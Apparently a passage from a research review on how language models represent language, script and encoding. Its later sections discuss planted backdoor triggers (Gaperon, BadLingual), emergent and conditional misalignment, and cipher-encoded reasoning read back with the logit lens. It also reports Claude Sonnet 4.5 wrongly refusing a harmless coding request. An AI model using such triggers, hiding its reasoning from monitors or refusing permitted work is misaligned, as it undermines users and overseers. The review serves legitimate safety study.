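Steering with one vector seems to correct the overall choice of language much better than it corrects individual words, so answering in the wrong language may be a different failure from inserting a stray foreign word. When Lopo and colleagues steered the original Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of lines in the right language rose by 65 percentage points. Within those lines, the share of words in the right script rose only from 73.5 to 77.2 percent, and it fell to 67.7 percent when they steered only the generated text,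 not the prompt.

### Removing language to improve reasoning

Language information is necessary for answering in the right language, but it might get in the way of other work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested this by removing some of it while models solved problems in up to eleven languages. At each layer, they averaged the last-token states in each language and found the subspace in which the averages differ. They then subtracted the part of the hidden state that lies in this subspace:

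h′ = h − λPh

Here P projects onto the subspace and λ sets how much of the language component to remove. Removal alone made Qwen-2.5-7B answer increasingly in English, so in the main experiments Zhao and colleagues removed the component in the middle layers and restored it in higher ones.

They tried ten models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters on three tests. Average accuracy rose in all thirty combinations of model and test:

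| Test | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Common sense (XWinograd) | 1.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Knowledge questions (M-MMLU) | 0.5 points | 4.0 points |

The consistency across languages is more convincing than the result for any single language. MGSM has 250 questions per language, so the largest relative gain, a doubling in Swahili from 3.2 to 6.4 percent, means 16 correct answers instead of 8. For Russian, the paper lists the same unedited model's score as 60.8 percent in one table and 71.2 percent in another. The edited model scores 73.6 percent, so the gain could be 12.8 points or 2.4.

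The edit raised Qwen-2.5-3B's average accuracy on the mathematics test from 55.8 to 59.0 percent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did slightly better, reaching 60.3 percent. Training on worked solutions lowered accuracy to 49.1 percent, possibly because the solutions were machine translations.

The edit may help partly for reasons unrelated to language, so these gains of a few percentage points may be larger than the accuracy lost to language information in the middle layers. Accuracy often rose on English questions too, although English should have the least to gain from removing differences between languages. In one model derived from Llama, it rose from 79.2 to 84.8 percent on the English mathematics problems. A comparison with the removal of random directions could rule out such reasons, but the main results compare edited models only with unedited ones.

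The edit also moved the states of other languages towards the English ones, which hardly moved. The models might reason better because their states are more like those for English, the language they have probably seen most, rather than because the states contain less information about language. The edit probably did not remove all of that information. When Punglia and colleagues removed a similar subspace, a newly trained probe could still identify the language almost perfectly.

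The removal improved accuracy and left the output language stable when it started in the lower or middle layers. In the upper layers, it made the models much less likely to reason and answer in the language of the question.

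## The same language in another script or encoding

Two experiments that change only a text's script seem to contradict each other. In one, a sentence activates mostly the same features in either alphabet, but in the other, the units that respond to a language are almost entirely different once its script changes.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne assembled 30 groups of three short English sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne translated them into Cyrillic Serbian with Google Translate, then used a fixed rule to convert the Cyrillic to Latin letters, and ran every version through five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers of each model, Karne recorded which of 65,536 SAE features were active at the last token and computed the Jaccard overlap between pairs of sentences.

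The same Serbian sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58 across all models and layers. The overlap was 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. So some features probably respond to Serbian in either alphabet, whatever the sentence is about.

The overlaps also depend on the size of the model:

| Pair of Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
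|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other alphabet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, other alphabet | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same alphabet | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, other alphabet | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing a sentence's script alters the active features less than rewording it does. This is true in the models with at least 4 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model the two changes have about the same effect, and in the smallest model changing the script has the larger effect.

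The paraphrases also give an estimate of how much the script itself contributes. Putting the paraphrase in the other alphabet lowers its overlap with the original by 0.12 in the smallest model, but by only 0.03 in the largest. For unrelated sentences, the drop shrinks from 0.06 to almost nothing. This suggests that the largest model doesn't have many features that respond to Cyrillic in general, because two unrelated Cyrillic sentences would share them and overlap more than unrelated sentences in different alphabets. It could still have a few. If 100 features were active at a time, one that marked the script would change the overlap by less than 0.01.

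An overlap of 0.65 is still well short of the 1 that two identical sentences would have. If both versions activate the same number of features, each shares about 79 percent of its features with the other. Most of the rest probably respond to particular words or spellings, since few can respond to the script as a whole.

Serbian texts appear in both alphabets, so a model could have memorised the two versions of a sentence as a pair. Karne answers that an original in one alphabet and its paraphrase in the other rarely occur together in training data, yet they overlap by 0.47. Memorised sentences are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have learned which Cyrillic spelling of each word goes with which Latin one.

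Agreement is more likely at the last token than at earlier ones, because the model has read the whole sentence by then and, if the sentences ended in a full stop, the token itself was the same in both alphabets. Karne also did not test whether the model uses the shared features.

### Other languages in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues studied English, Spanish and nine languages not normally written in Latin letters, including Hindi, Russian and Korean. They used a program to rewrite ordinary sentences in Latin letters, once with accents and once without. They then looked for units associated with each language in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A unit is either an SAE feature or a neuron (a single number inside a feed-forward block).

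To find these units, they estimated how often each unit was active in each language and scaled these frequencies to add up to 1. If p(l) is the scaled frequency for language l, the unit's entropy is

H = −Σₗ p(l) log₂ p(l)

A neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it responds to only one language, to 3.46 bits, if it responds equally to all eleven. Verma and colleagues discarded rarely active neurons and kept the 1 percent with the lowest entropy. They repeated this search for each way of writing the sentences and compared the resulting sets of neurons.

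A language's units in its own script and in Latin letters typically overlapped by less than 0.3, with an average of about 0.11 for Llama-3.2-1B. Even removing the accents from the Latin version replaced most of the units. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, leaving an overlap of around 0.60. Verma and colleagues conclude that these units mostly detect how a language is written.

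The units for romanized text, meaning text converted to Latin letters, had almost no overlap with those for English. The team infers that the model does not process romanized Hindi as though it were English. That may be right, but the selection favours units that respond to few languages, so it tends to exclude units that respond to both romanized text and English.

Repeating the search for each script can also drop a unit whose response to a language has not changed. Suppose a unit is active on 80 percent of Hindi tokens in either script. In the first search, it is active on 10 percent of tokens in each of Russian and Korean, so its entropy over the three languages is 0.92 bits. In the second search, all three languages are in Latin letters, and the unit is active on 80 percent of Russian and Korean tokens too. Its entropy rises to 1.58 bits, the maximum for three languages. The method might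 therefore select the unit in the first search and reject it in the second.

The models may also have failed to understand some of the romanized text. Verma and colleagues tested this by having them translate it into English. These are the scores for similarity to a reference translation:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, own script → romanized | Gemma-2-9B, own script → romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
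| Hindi | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.76 → 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.33 |
| Korean | 0.68 → 0.14 | 0.71 → 0.20 |

Verma and colleagues say that these scores rule out poor understanding as the explanation for the low overlap. This is convincing for Russian, but the Korean scores suggest poor understanding. Writing Chinese in Latin letters also loses some of the content, because *shì* can stand for 是 ("is"), 事 ("matter") or 市 ("city"), among others.

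The team also tested what the units do by replacing their activity on Hindi text with their average activity on English. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Replacing the units that respond to Hindi only in Devanagari raised perplexity almost eightfold in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity fell by 69 percent, but only because the model often switched from Hindi to English. Replacing the units that respond to Hindi in both scripts raised perplexity by only 5 or 6 percent in these models. The Llama models therefore seem to rely on script-specific units to keep writing Hindi. Gemma-2-2B fits this pattern less well, because replacing its shared units more than doubled perplexity.

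In their summary, Verma and colleagues say almost the opposite, that the units most important for writing text are those that survive changes of surface form. This claim comes mainly from the experiment with shuffled words, where switching off the units that survive shuffling made Llama-3.2-1B produce words that began in one script and ended in another, such as "कriminal". But units that survive a change of word order may still depend on the script. Verma and colleagues suggest that script-specific processing could also explain why refusals change with the script, but they did not measure refusals.

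### Two ways of counting

Karne counted every active feature, including those for the content of the sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only units that distinguish a language from others, which excludes most features for content. Under one of their rules, an SAE feature qualifies only if it is active in at least 98 percent of the sentences in some language. A feature for food could not qualify, because most sentences are not about food.

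Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 100 features in each alphabet, and 80 are shared. The union has 120 features, so the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Suppose also that 75 of the shared features represent content and respond in any language, while the other 5 respond to Serbian in either alphabet. If the experimenter discards the 75, each version has 25 features left, of which 5 are shared. The overlap falls to 5/45, or 0.11, although nothing in the model has changed. The two overlaps in this invented example are close to Karne's 0.65 for the largest Gemma model and the 0.11 for Llama-3.2-1B.

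Serbian is also an easier case than romanized Hindi or Korean, because models have probably seen plenty of text in both its alphabets. Most people who write Hindi in Latin letters spell it informally rather than by the program's rules, and Russian in Latin letters is fairly rare, so models would have had less opportunity to connect the romanized text with the original script.

The choice of layers and tokens may add to the difference. Karne averaged over early, middle and late layers, but looked only at the end of each sentence. Verma and colleagues examined feed-forward blocks at every token. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, which fits the usual convergence in the middle layers. The overlap of SAE features showed no such peak in that model.

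Both studies found more overlap in larger models. In the romanization experiment, it rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. The most useful next experiment would be to apply Verma and colleagues' selection to Serbian. If the overlap remained low, unfamiliar spelling could not explain it.

### Choosing the script of the answer

A model can write Hindi in Devanagari or in Latin letters. *The Latin Substrate* studied how models select the script, using 900 Hindi and 900 Arabic sentences, each written in both its native script and Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could barely distinguish the two scripts in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in the later ones. The average hidden states for the two scripts also grew further apart with depth.

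The low accuracy in the early layers is surprising, because Devanagari and Latin text consist of different tokens and even their average embeddings should be easy to tell apart. The probe may have been poorly suited to the early layers, where hidden states are smaller. The growing separation in the late layers is more believable, because the model has to select tokens in one script there. It also fits Chang and colleagues' finding that the earliest layers and the last layer of XLM-R grouped languages by script.

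The experimenters next computed the difference between the average states for the two scripts at each layer, scaled it to a length of 1 and added a multiple of it to the hidden states in every layer. A multiple of 0.25 was enough to switch the script of most answers in either direction. For instance, Llama answered a question about time management written in Devanagari with sensible advice in romanized Hindi. Switching from Latin letters to the other script worked more reliably, and with a smaller multiple, than the reverse.

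A vector averaged over Hindi and Arabic also worked on other languages. Pushing towards Latin script turned most Cyrillic, Greek, Chinese and Thai output into Latin letters. Pushing away from Latin script had less predictable results, with Polish drifting towards Cyrillic, French towards Arabic script and Indonesian towards Thai script. But the experimenters identified only the script of the output. The text in Thai script might be in Thai rather than Indonesian, which would mean the vector had also changed the language.

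Speech recognition is a cleaner case because a recording has no script, so any script direction in the model must represent the script of the output. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) found such directions in every layer of the part of the model that writes the transcript. Adding one can make the model transcribe spoken Italian in Cyrillic letters, spelled roughly as the words sound. A single good pair of examples can be enough to compute the direction.

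### Five attention heads

*The Latin Substrate* also used activation patching to find where Llama-3.1-8B chooses the script. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and this model has 1,024 heads in total. The experimenters ran 50 sentences in both scripts, copied one head's output at the last token from one run into the other, and measured the change in

m = log Σ exp(z of native-script tokens) − log Σ exp(z of Latin tokens)

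where z is the score that the model gives to a token. Raising m by 2 multiplies the odds of a native-script token by about 7.4, while a change of 0.3 multiplies them by only 1.35.

Copying from Devanagari runs into Latin ones had effects of up to about 2 for a few heads in the later layers and almost no effect for most others. Copying in the opposite direction had effects of only up to about 0.3, and no head stood out.

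They then intervened on the strongest heads while the model answered 70 new prompts. The table gives the share of answers that switched script:

| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five heads for the first token only | 36% | 4% |
| Copy five heads for every token | 100% | 77% |
| Set ten heads to zero | 0% | 20% |

Copying only the top three heads switched none of the answers, and neither did copying five random heads. The top five heads are therefore enough to make the model answer in Devanagari if the copying continues throughout the answer. But the model can usually write Devanagari without them. When the experimenters set the top ten heads to zero, 80 percent of the answers stayed in that script.

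The strongest heads for Hindi and Arabic were largely the same, and copying them also switched the script in most of the five other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. This suggests that the heads are not specific to one writing system. The interventions worked less well in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because the task is spread across more heads.

These experiments do not always separate script from language. Asked in Marathi for a short story, Llama began one in Marathi about a bird. With the heads copied from a romanized run, it instead began a story in romanized Hindi about a boy called Ravi. Marathi and Hindi share a script and many words, so the patch may have carried over a preference for Hindi. Without any patching, when the prompt was in romanized Marathi, the model offered something that needed "5-6 ingredient", apparently because it read *gosht*, Marathi for "story",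 as the Hindi word for "meat".

### Latin letters as the default

The simplest explanation for why Devanagari is easier to impose than to remove is that these models write in Latin letters unless something pushes them towards another script, and several parts of the model can provide that push. Suppose Latin letters have a default score of 2. When the prompt is in Devanagari, the five heads add 3 to the score for Devanagari and the rest of the model adds 2.5. Copying the heads' output into a run with a Latin-script prompt gives Devanagari a score of 3, which is higher than 2, so the model switches to Devanagari. Removing their output from a run with a Devanagari prompt leaves Devanagari with 2.5, which is still higher than 2, so the answer stays in Devanagari.

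The ranking of the heads probably exaggerates the asymmetry. The experimenters ranked each head by the sum of its effects in both directions, and the effects towards Devanagari were several times larger. The top five are therefore mainly the heads that promote Devanagari, and a different set might have been better at producing Latin letters. Using the top ten reduced the asymmetry.

*The Latin Substrate* proposes that models convert text between scripts by way of Latin letters. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into tokens. When Llama-2-13B had to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the middle and upper layers showed the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari letters appeared. Similar fragments appeared in other models, and when the target script was Arabic, Cyrillic, Greek or Telugu.

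This shows that the states resemble those for Latin fragments, but not that the model needs to pass through a Latin-script stage. Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens is biased towards English, and it may be biased towards Latin letters for the same reason. Converting a word between scripts also depends on its sounds, which Latin fragments often represent, so an ordinary answer in Hindi may not involve the same process.

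### Base64 and simple ciphers

There is much less evidence on encodings. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found SAE features for Base64 in a small one-layer transformer. An SAE with 512 features had one for Base64, while an SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to Base64 strings that decode to readable text. The tokenizer usually merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token seldom follows another, and the digit feature correspondingly gave digits low scores as the next token.

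These features help predict the next token, which is the main theoretical reason for a model to retain surface form. A one-layer model could learn which character patterns are typical of encoded prose without decoding any of it, so the presence of these features does not show that a model understood the encoded text.

Later work gives some evidence that a larger model can represent the content in plain English while it writes in a cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) took a 70-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers and trained it to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and then answer in English. The training data were 85,500 of the model's own responses, with the reasoning converted to ROT-13. They tested the trained model on 50 questions that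 required two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where a famous person was born. The encoded reasoning usually identified the right person and state.

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens to a model writing in cipher and often found the English version of the next word in the intermediate and later layers, most clearly around layer 58 of 80. They reconstructed much of the reasoning from these English words without using the cipher. The last layers evidently turn an English-like representation into cipher, much as they turn a shared concept into a word of the output language.

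The training may have encouraged this arrangement, because Fang and Marks changed the model only slightly and its new reasoning was a letter-by-letter conversion of its old English reasoning. The easiest solution was probably to keep the old computation and add a conversion at the end. They warn that a model might not stay as close to English if it developed its own code through reinforcement learning.

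A model may also recognise that text is encoded without being able to read it. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, in seven of eight models, probes on hidden states almost perfectly detected kinds of encoding that the probes had not been trained on. Reading the text is harder. In one example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in ROT-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, but got the same sentence wrong when the shift was two places. ROT-13 is about 60 times more common than the two-place shift in internet text. Even in ROT-13, GPT-4 replaced unlikely words, turning "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users".

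Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 was, but experimenters still have to check that a model can decode a text before attributing a difference in its behaviour to the encoding. Karne's design would work well for comparing a model's hidden states, layer by layer, on the same sentences in plain text and in Base64, using only sentences that the model decodes correctly.

### Letter case and spelling

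Changing the case of a letter is an even smaller edit, but it affects models' attention. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested nine language models and four models that also process images. They put the part of a text that contained the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. The capitalised words received more attention in every text model that did not reason before answering. Alternating capitals and lower-case letters had a similar effect. The effect was weaker in models that reasoned first.

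More attention to the answer did not reliably make the models more accurate, and alternating case sometimes made them less accurate. Surface form therefore affected the models internally without predictably changing their performance. The internal effect may be partly due to tokenization, because words in capitals often split into different tokens. Capitals can also carry meaning by conveying emphasis, so a model that gives them more weight may be reading the text correctly.

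Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated the effect of misspelling from the effect of different tokens. They gave Gemma, Llama and Qwen models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word defined, in this case "cygnet". They then inserted stray characters, as in "a youneg s5wan". A misspelled word often splits into more tokens, so they also prepared correctly spelled versions with as many tokens as the misspelled ones, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". They selected the 0.5 percent of neurons whose activity on the misspelled text most exceeded their activity on either correctly spelled version.

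All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 models also had many in the early layers, while Llama and Qwen had more in the late ones. Tsuji and colleagues propose that the neurons help the model to recover the intended word, and tested this by switching them off:

| Model | Correct spelling: random neurons off / selected neurons off | Misspelled: random neurons off / selected neurons off |
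|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% / 84% | 87% / 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% / 93% | 96% / 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% / 96% | 94% / 91% |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones, but the drop was almost exactly as large on correctly spelled text as on misspelled text. The neurons are therefore useful for processing text in general, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment gives little reason to think they specialise in repairing typos.

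Spelling can also suggest something about the writer, so information about an unusual spelling can be useful to a model even after it has recovered the word. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared the social impressions that people and language models form from unconventional spellings. The models were good at giving the standard spelling of each variant, so their ratings did not simply reflect a failure to recognise the words. But a high correlation with human ratings would be weak evidence that a model has learned the social meaning of each variant, because, as the study points out, a model can score well just by distinguishing conventional spellings from all others.

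## Models trained to react to a surface trigger

Changing the script of a text changes many things inside a model at once, so it is hard to tell which change alters the output. Some experiments avoid this problem by training a model to react to a cue the experimenters chose. They show that training can tie behaviour to a surface cue and, in one family of models, how the signal gets from the cue to the output. These results leave open whether ordinary safety training creates such a link by accident.

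### A Latin phrase that switches the language

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English–French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless hidden triggers, which security researchers call backdoors, in the pretraining data. After the invented Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", an English text continues in French, and after a second phrase it continues in German. In one training example, an English sentence breaks off after "large volumes", the phrase follows, and the sentence resumes with "de données". Nothing in the phrase refers to French, so the models can only have learned the connection from such examples.

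In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger works 98.9 percent of the time. But planting a trigger does not always succeed. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) also tested Apertus, a model family whose developers had included only 50 trigger conversations, repeated twice. In early tests, the released models did not react reliably to the trigger.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary language selection

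In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Gaperon triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary language selection. They translated 1,000 English passages and used activation patching to make two comparisons. To find the trigger heads, they compared an English passage followed by the real trigger with the same passage followed by a fake Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. To find the language heads, they compared a passage in another language, for example French, with its English version, both without triggers. In each comparison, they copied each head's average output from the first condition into the second and measured how much more likely this made the first token of the French continuation.

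They then compared the ten strongest heads from each list. Three to six of the ten were the same, depending on the model and language (a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 to 0.43). The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the heads are not a by-product of planting the triggers.

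The most strongly shared head also produced similar output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant pathways for French because their training data contained so much of it. That is plausible, but it means that the shared heads are not necessary for the French trigger.

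### Three stages in the 8-billion-parameter model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the middle-sized model. They measured the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, and found three stages.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words largely regardless of order. The trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 69.8 percent of the time when the word order was completely reversed. When the experimenters shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the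 model still favoured French on only 12 percent of prompts.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that last position. The experimenters trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text in every layer, but they classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still present, because about 95 percent of the effect disappeared when the experimenters replaced the state at the last position, in any one layer, with the state from a run without the trigger.

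The feed-forward block in the last layer converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounts for about 62 percent of the total effect. The attention block in layer 17 adds about 22 percent, but its contribution varies a lot between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not determine what it does.

### Does the trigger use the normal language machinery?

The two studies seem to disagree. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through the model's existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it works through directions that ordinary language processing does not use.

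Both papers can be right about different parts of the network. The heads that stand out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' comparisons for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. A late head that promotes French words will rank highly in both comparisons, however the model came to select French. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French share a final stage, but not that the model reaches that stage in the same way. Kulumba and colleagues also say that the last feed-forward block processes the two signals alike. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they used ordinary French only as a reference for probes and directions and did not patch it.

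The claim of a separate route needs more caution. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but they also report that this direction is poorly defined there. They calculated it from 30 pairs of translated sentences by subtracting the English state from the French one. If a single direction marked French, the 30 differences would be similar, but they were similar only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes fail, the differences varied so much that, in the paper's words, there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

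The remaining, narrower finding is that probes trained on ordinary French miss the trigger's signal. This could happen for at least two reasons even if the model doesn't represent that signal in a special place. The probes learned from only 60 sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions separate 60 points perfectly, and training may have settled on one that the trigger does not affect. The probes may also have been right to classify triggered prompts as English, since these are English texts whose next word should be French. If the probes also classify an ordinary English request for a French translation as English, their result on triggered prompts would not be unusual.

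Antoun and colleagues searched the same model for SAE features that respond to the trigger but not to translation requests or ordinary training text. Some features in layer 15 made this distinction perfectly. In the best case, adding a single feature's direction made the model continue 95 percent of ordinary English prompts in French. Switching off a group of candidate features reduced the trigger's success rate by up to 79 percentage points. These results suggest that the middle of the network has at least some mechanisms specific to the trigger. But the best detection and the best control can come from different SAEs, so these figures do not establish that one feature both detects the trigger and switches the language. A second type of SAE produced equally good detectors whose directions almost never switched the language.

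Many features in the attention and feed-forward outputs also detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. In the middle layers, by contrast, the probes failed to detect a signal that the model uses.

The three-number model of cats and dogs shows how easily this happens. Suppose we add a fourth number, which is 0 in ordinary text and 5 after the trigger. The English "cat" is then (10, 0, 1, 0) in ordinary text and (10, 0, 1, 5) after the trigger. A probe trained on ordinary text relies on the third number, because the fourth never varies there, so it classifies both as English. Suppose also that the last layer subtracts the fourth number from the third and writes French whenever the result is negative. After the trigger, the result is 1 − 5 = −4, so the model writes French.

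### A language as the trigger

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the language of the prompt as the trigger. Several open models were fine-tuned on question-answering and classification data. Typically, 5 percent of the examples were in a chosen language and had a bad answer, either insulting or wrong. In most tests, the models then gave the bad answer to more than 90 percent of prompts in that language, with little change in their accuracy in English. The trigger worked with French, German and Italian, which use the same alphabet as English, so it does not depend on a change of script. However, the main checks of normal behaviour used English, so a model trained with German as the trigger, for example, might have learned to react to any language other than English.

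These figures overstate how much the models learned about the language, because the behaviour depended on the combination of language and task. When the training examples all came from one set of common-sense questions, the French trigger worked 96.6 percent of the time on that set, but only 5.8 percent of the time on questions about physical objects and 8.4 percent on yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues needed a more elaborate training method to make the behaviour carry over to other tasks, and it only partly worked.

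A single invented token can also be a cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to a context that users never see. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in the context the token names. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, with the token in every system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model).

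Without the token, the model misbehaved in 17 percent of cases on questions unrelated to the advice. A control model that had the same text in its system prompts, but had never been given the documents, misbehaved in 41 percent. The token's form alone was therefore not enough to confine the misbehaviour to prompts containing it, which makes sense because every fine-tuning example contained the token, so none showed the model how to behave without it. Even with the documents, prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour when the token was absent. The method also did not work robustly in a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

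### Conditional misalignment

In all these cases, someone created the trigger deliberately. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can also create one unintentionally. It builds on an earlier finding called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in general, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing in ordinary data, adding ordinary training afterwards, or using an inoculation prompt, which is an instruction that asks for or explains the bad behaviour during training and is absent later.

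Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models in these ways and asked them eight open-ended questions, usually 100 times each, with and without a cue resembling the training data. Other language models judged the answers. For the last row of the table, the researchers asked only for the model's name.

| Fine-tuning data | Cue in the test | Kind of cue | Bad answers without cue → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
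| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Format | under 0.4% → 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | The same instruction | Format | near 0% → 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless other recipes (GPT-4o) | Question about fishing or the sea | Topic | 0% → 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Note that the answer is for a class | Stated purpose | near 0% → 7.1% |
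| 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, 3,000 ordinary ones (GPT-4.1) | Instruction to put the answer between START and END markers | Format | nothing unusual → 31% gave the name Hitler |

None of these cues is a language, script, encoding or spelling. The START and END markers come closest to pure surface form, since they carry no information about the answer's content. The Python instruction is more ambiguous because it also suggests that the task is about programming. The fishing questions differ from the ordinary ones in meaning.

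The experiments with inoculation prompts give a better hint that wording can matter apart from meaning. Training on the Hitler data with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate of the persona to almost zero in most models when they were tested without a system prompt, but using the same prompt in the test raised it to nearly 100 percent. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, although it means the opposite. However, results varied widely between training runs, and after training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back.

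*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their hidden states are closer to those of the training prompt. These prompts may be close to the training prompt in wording, meaning or both, so the finding does not show which one matters.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it wrote itself, the exact inoculation prompt caused misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Harmless variants of the prompt no longer caused any misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated a version of the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers among 721, in line with the low rate in the original study.

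Emergent misalignment may be less robust than it first seemed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. For example, models seemed to recover quickly with good data, but the quick recovery largely disappeared once the responses had equal lengths. This sensitivity is a reason to doubt some comparisons between differently trained models, but it is less of a problem when comparing one trained model with and without a cue.

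### Cues in ordinary post-training

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether ordinary training teaches models to react to surface triggers. Developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it on many separate collections of data, each with its own style, and the model can learn to respond to the style instead of the content. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public. In one of its mathematics collections, 23 percent of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the others. Most of that collection's answers use a Python module for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their content, made the model use the module 50 percent more often and lowered its accuracy. The model had therefore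 learned to react to a surface cue, in nearly the strict sense, that nobody had planted in its training data.

In another case, Murray and colleagues tested the cause by changing the training data. About 250 examples had taught the model to correct questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, made the error less common.

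They also found misplaced refusals in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words like "invoice" and "voucher", apparently because it treated them as signs of financial fraud. Their search tool is designed to find failures, so its results do not show how often users would encounter one. They also could not trace these refusals to training data, because the companies keep it private. The example does not show that refusal depends on surface form, since vocabulary is part of a request's content.

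### Possible and actual conditioning

These experiments show that a model can learn to condition its behaviour on a surface cue, and that this can happen by accident, but not that standard safety training makes refusal depend on the language or script of a request. The conditioning mostly required training data that contrasted examples with the cue and examples without it. Gaperon was trained on English text that continued in French after the trigger phrase and in English without it. In the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code misbehaved 20 percent of the time even without a coding cue. When ordinary chat made up 10 percent of the data, the rate fell below 0.4 percent without the cue but was still 25 percent with it. The model learned from the chat examples to behave well outside coding contexts.

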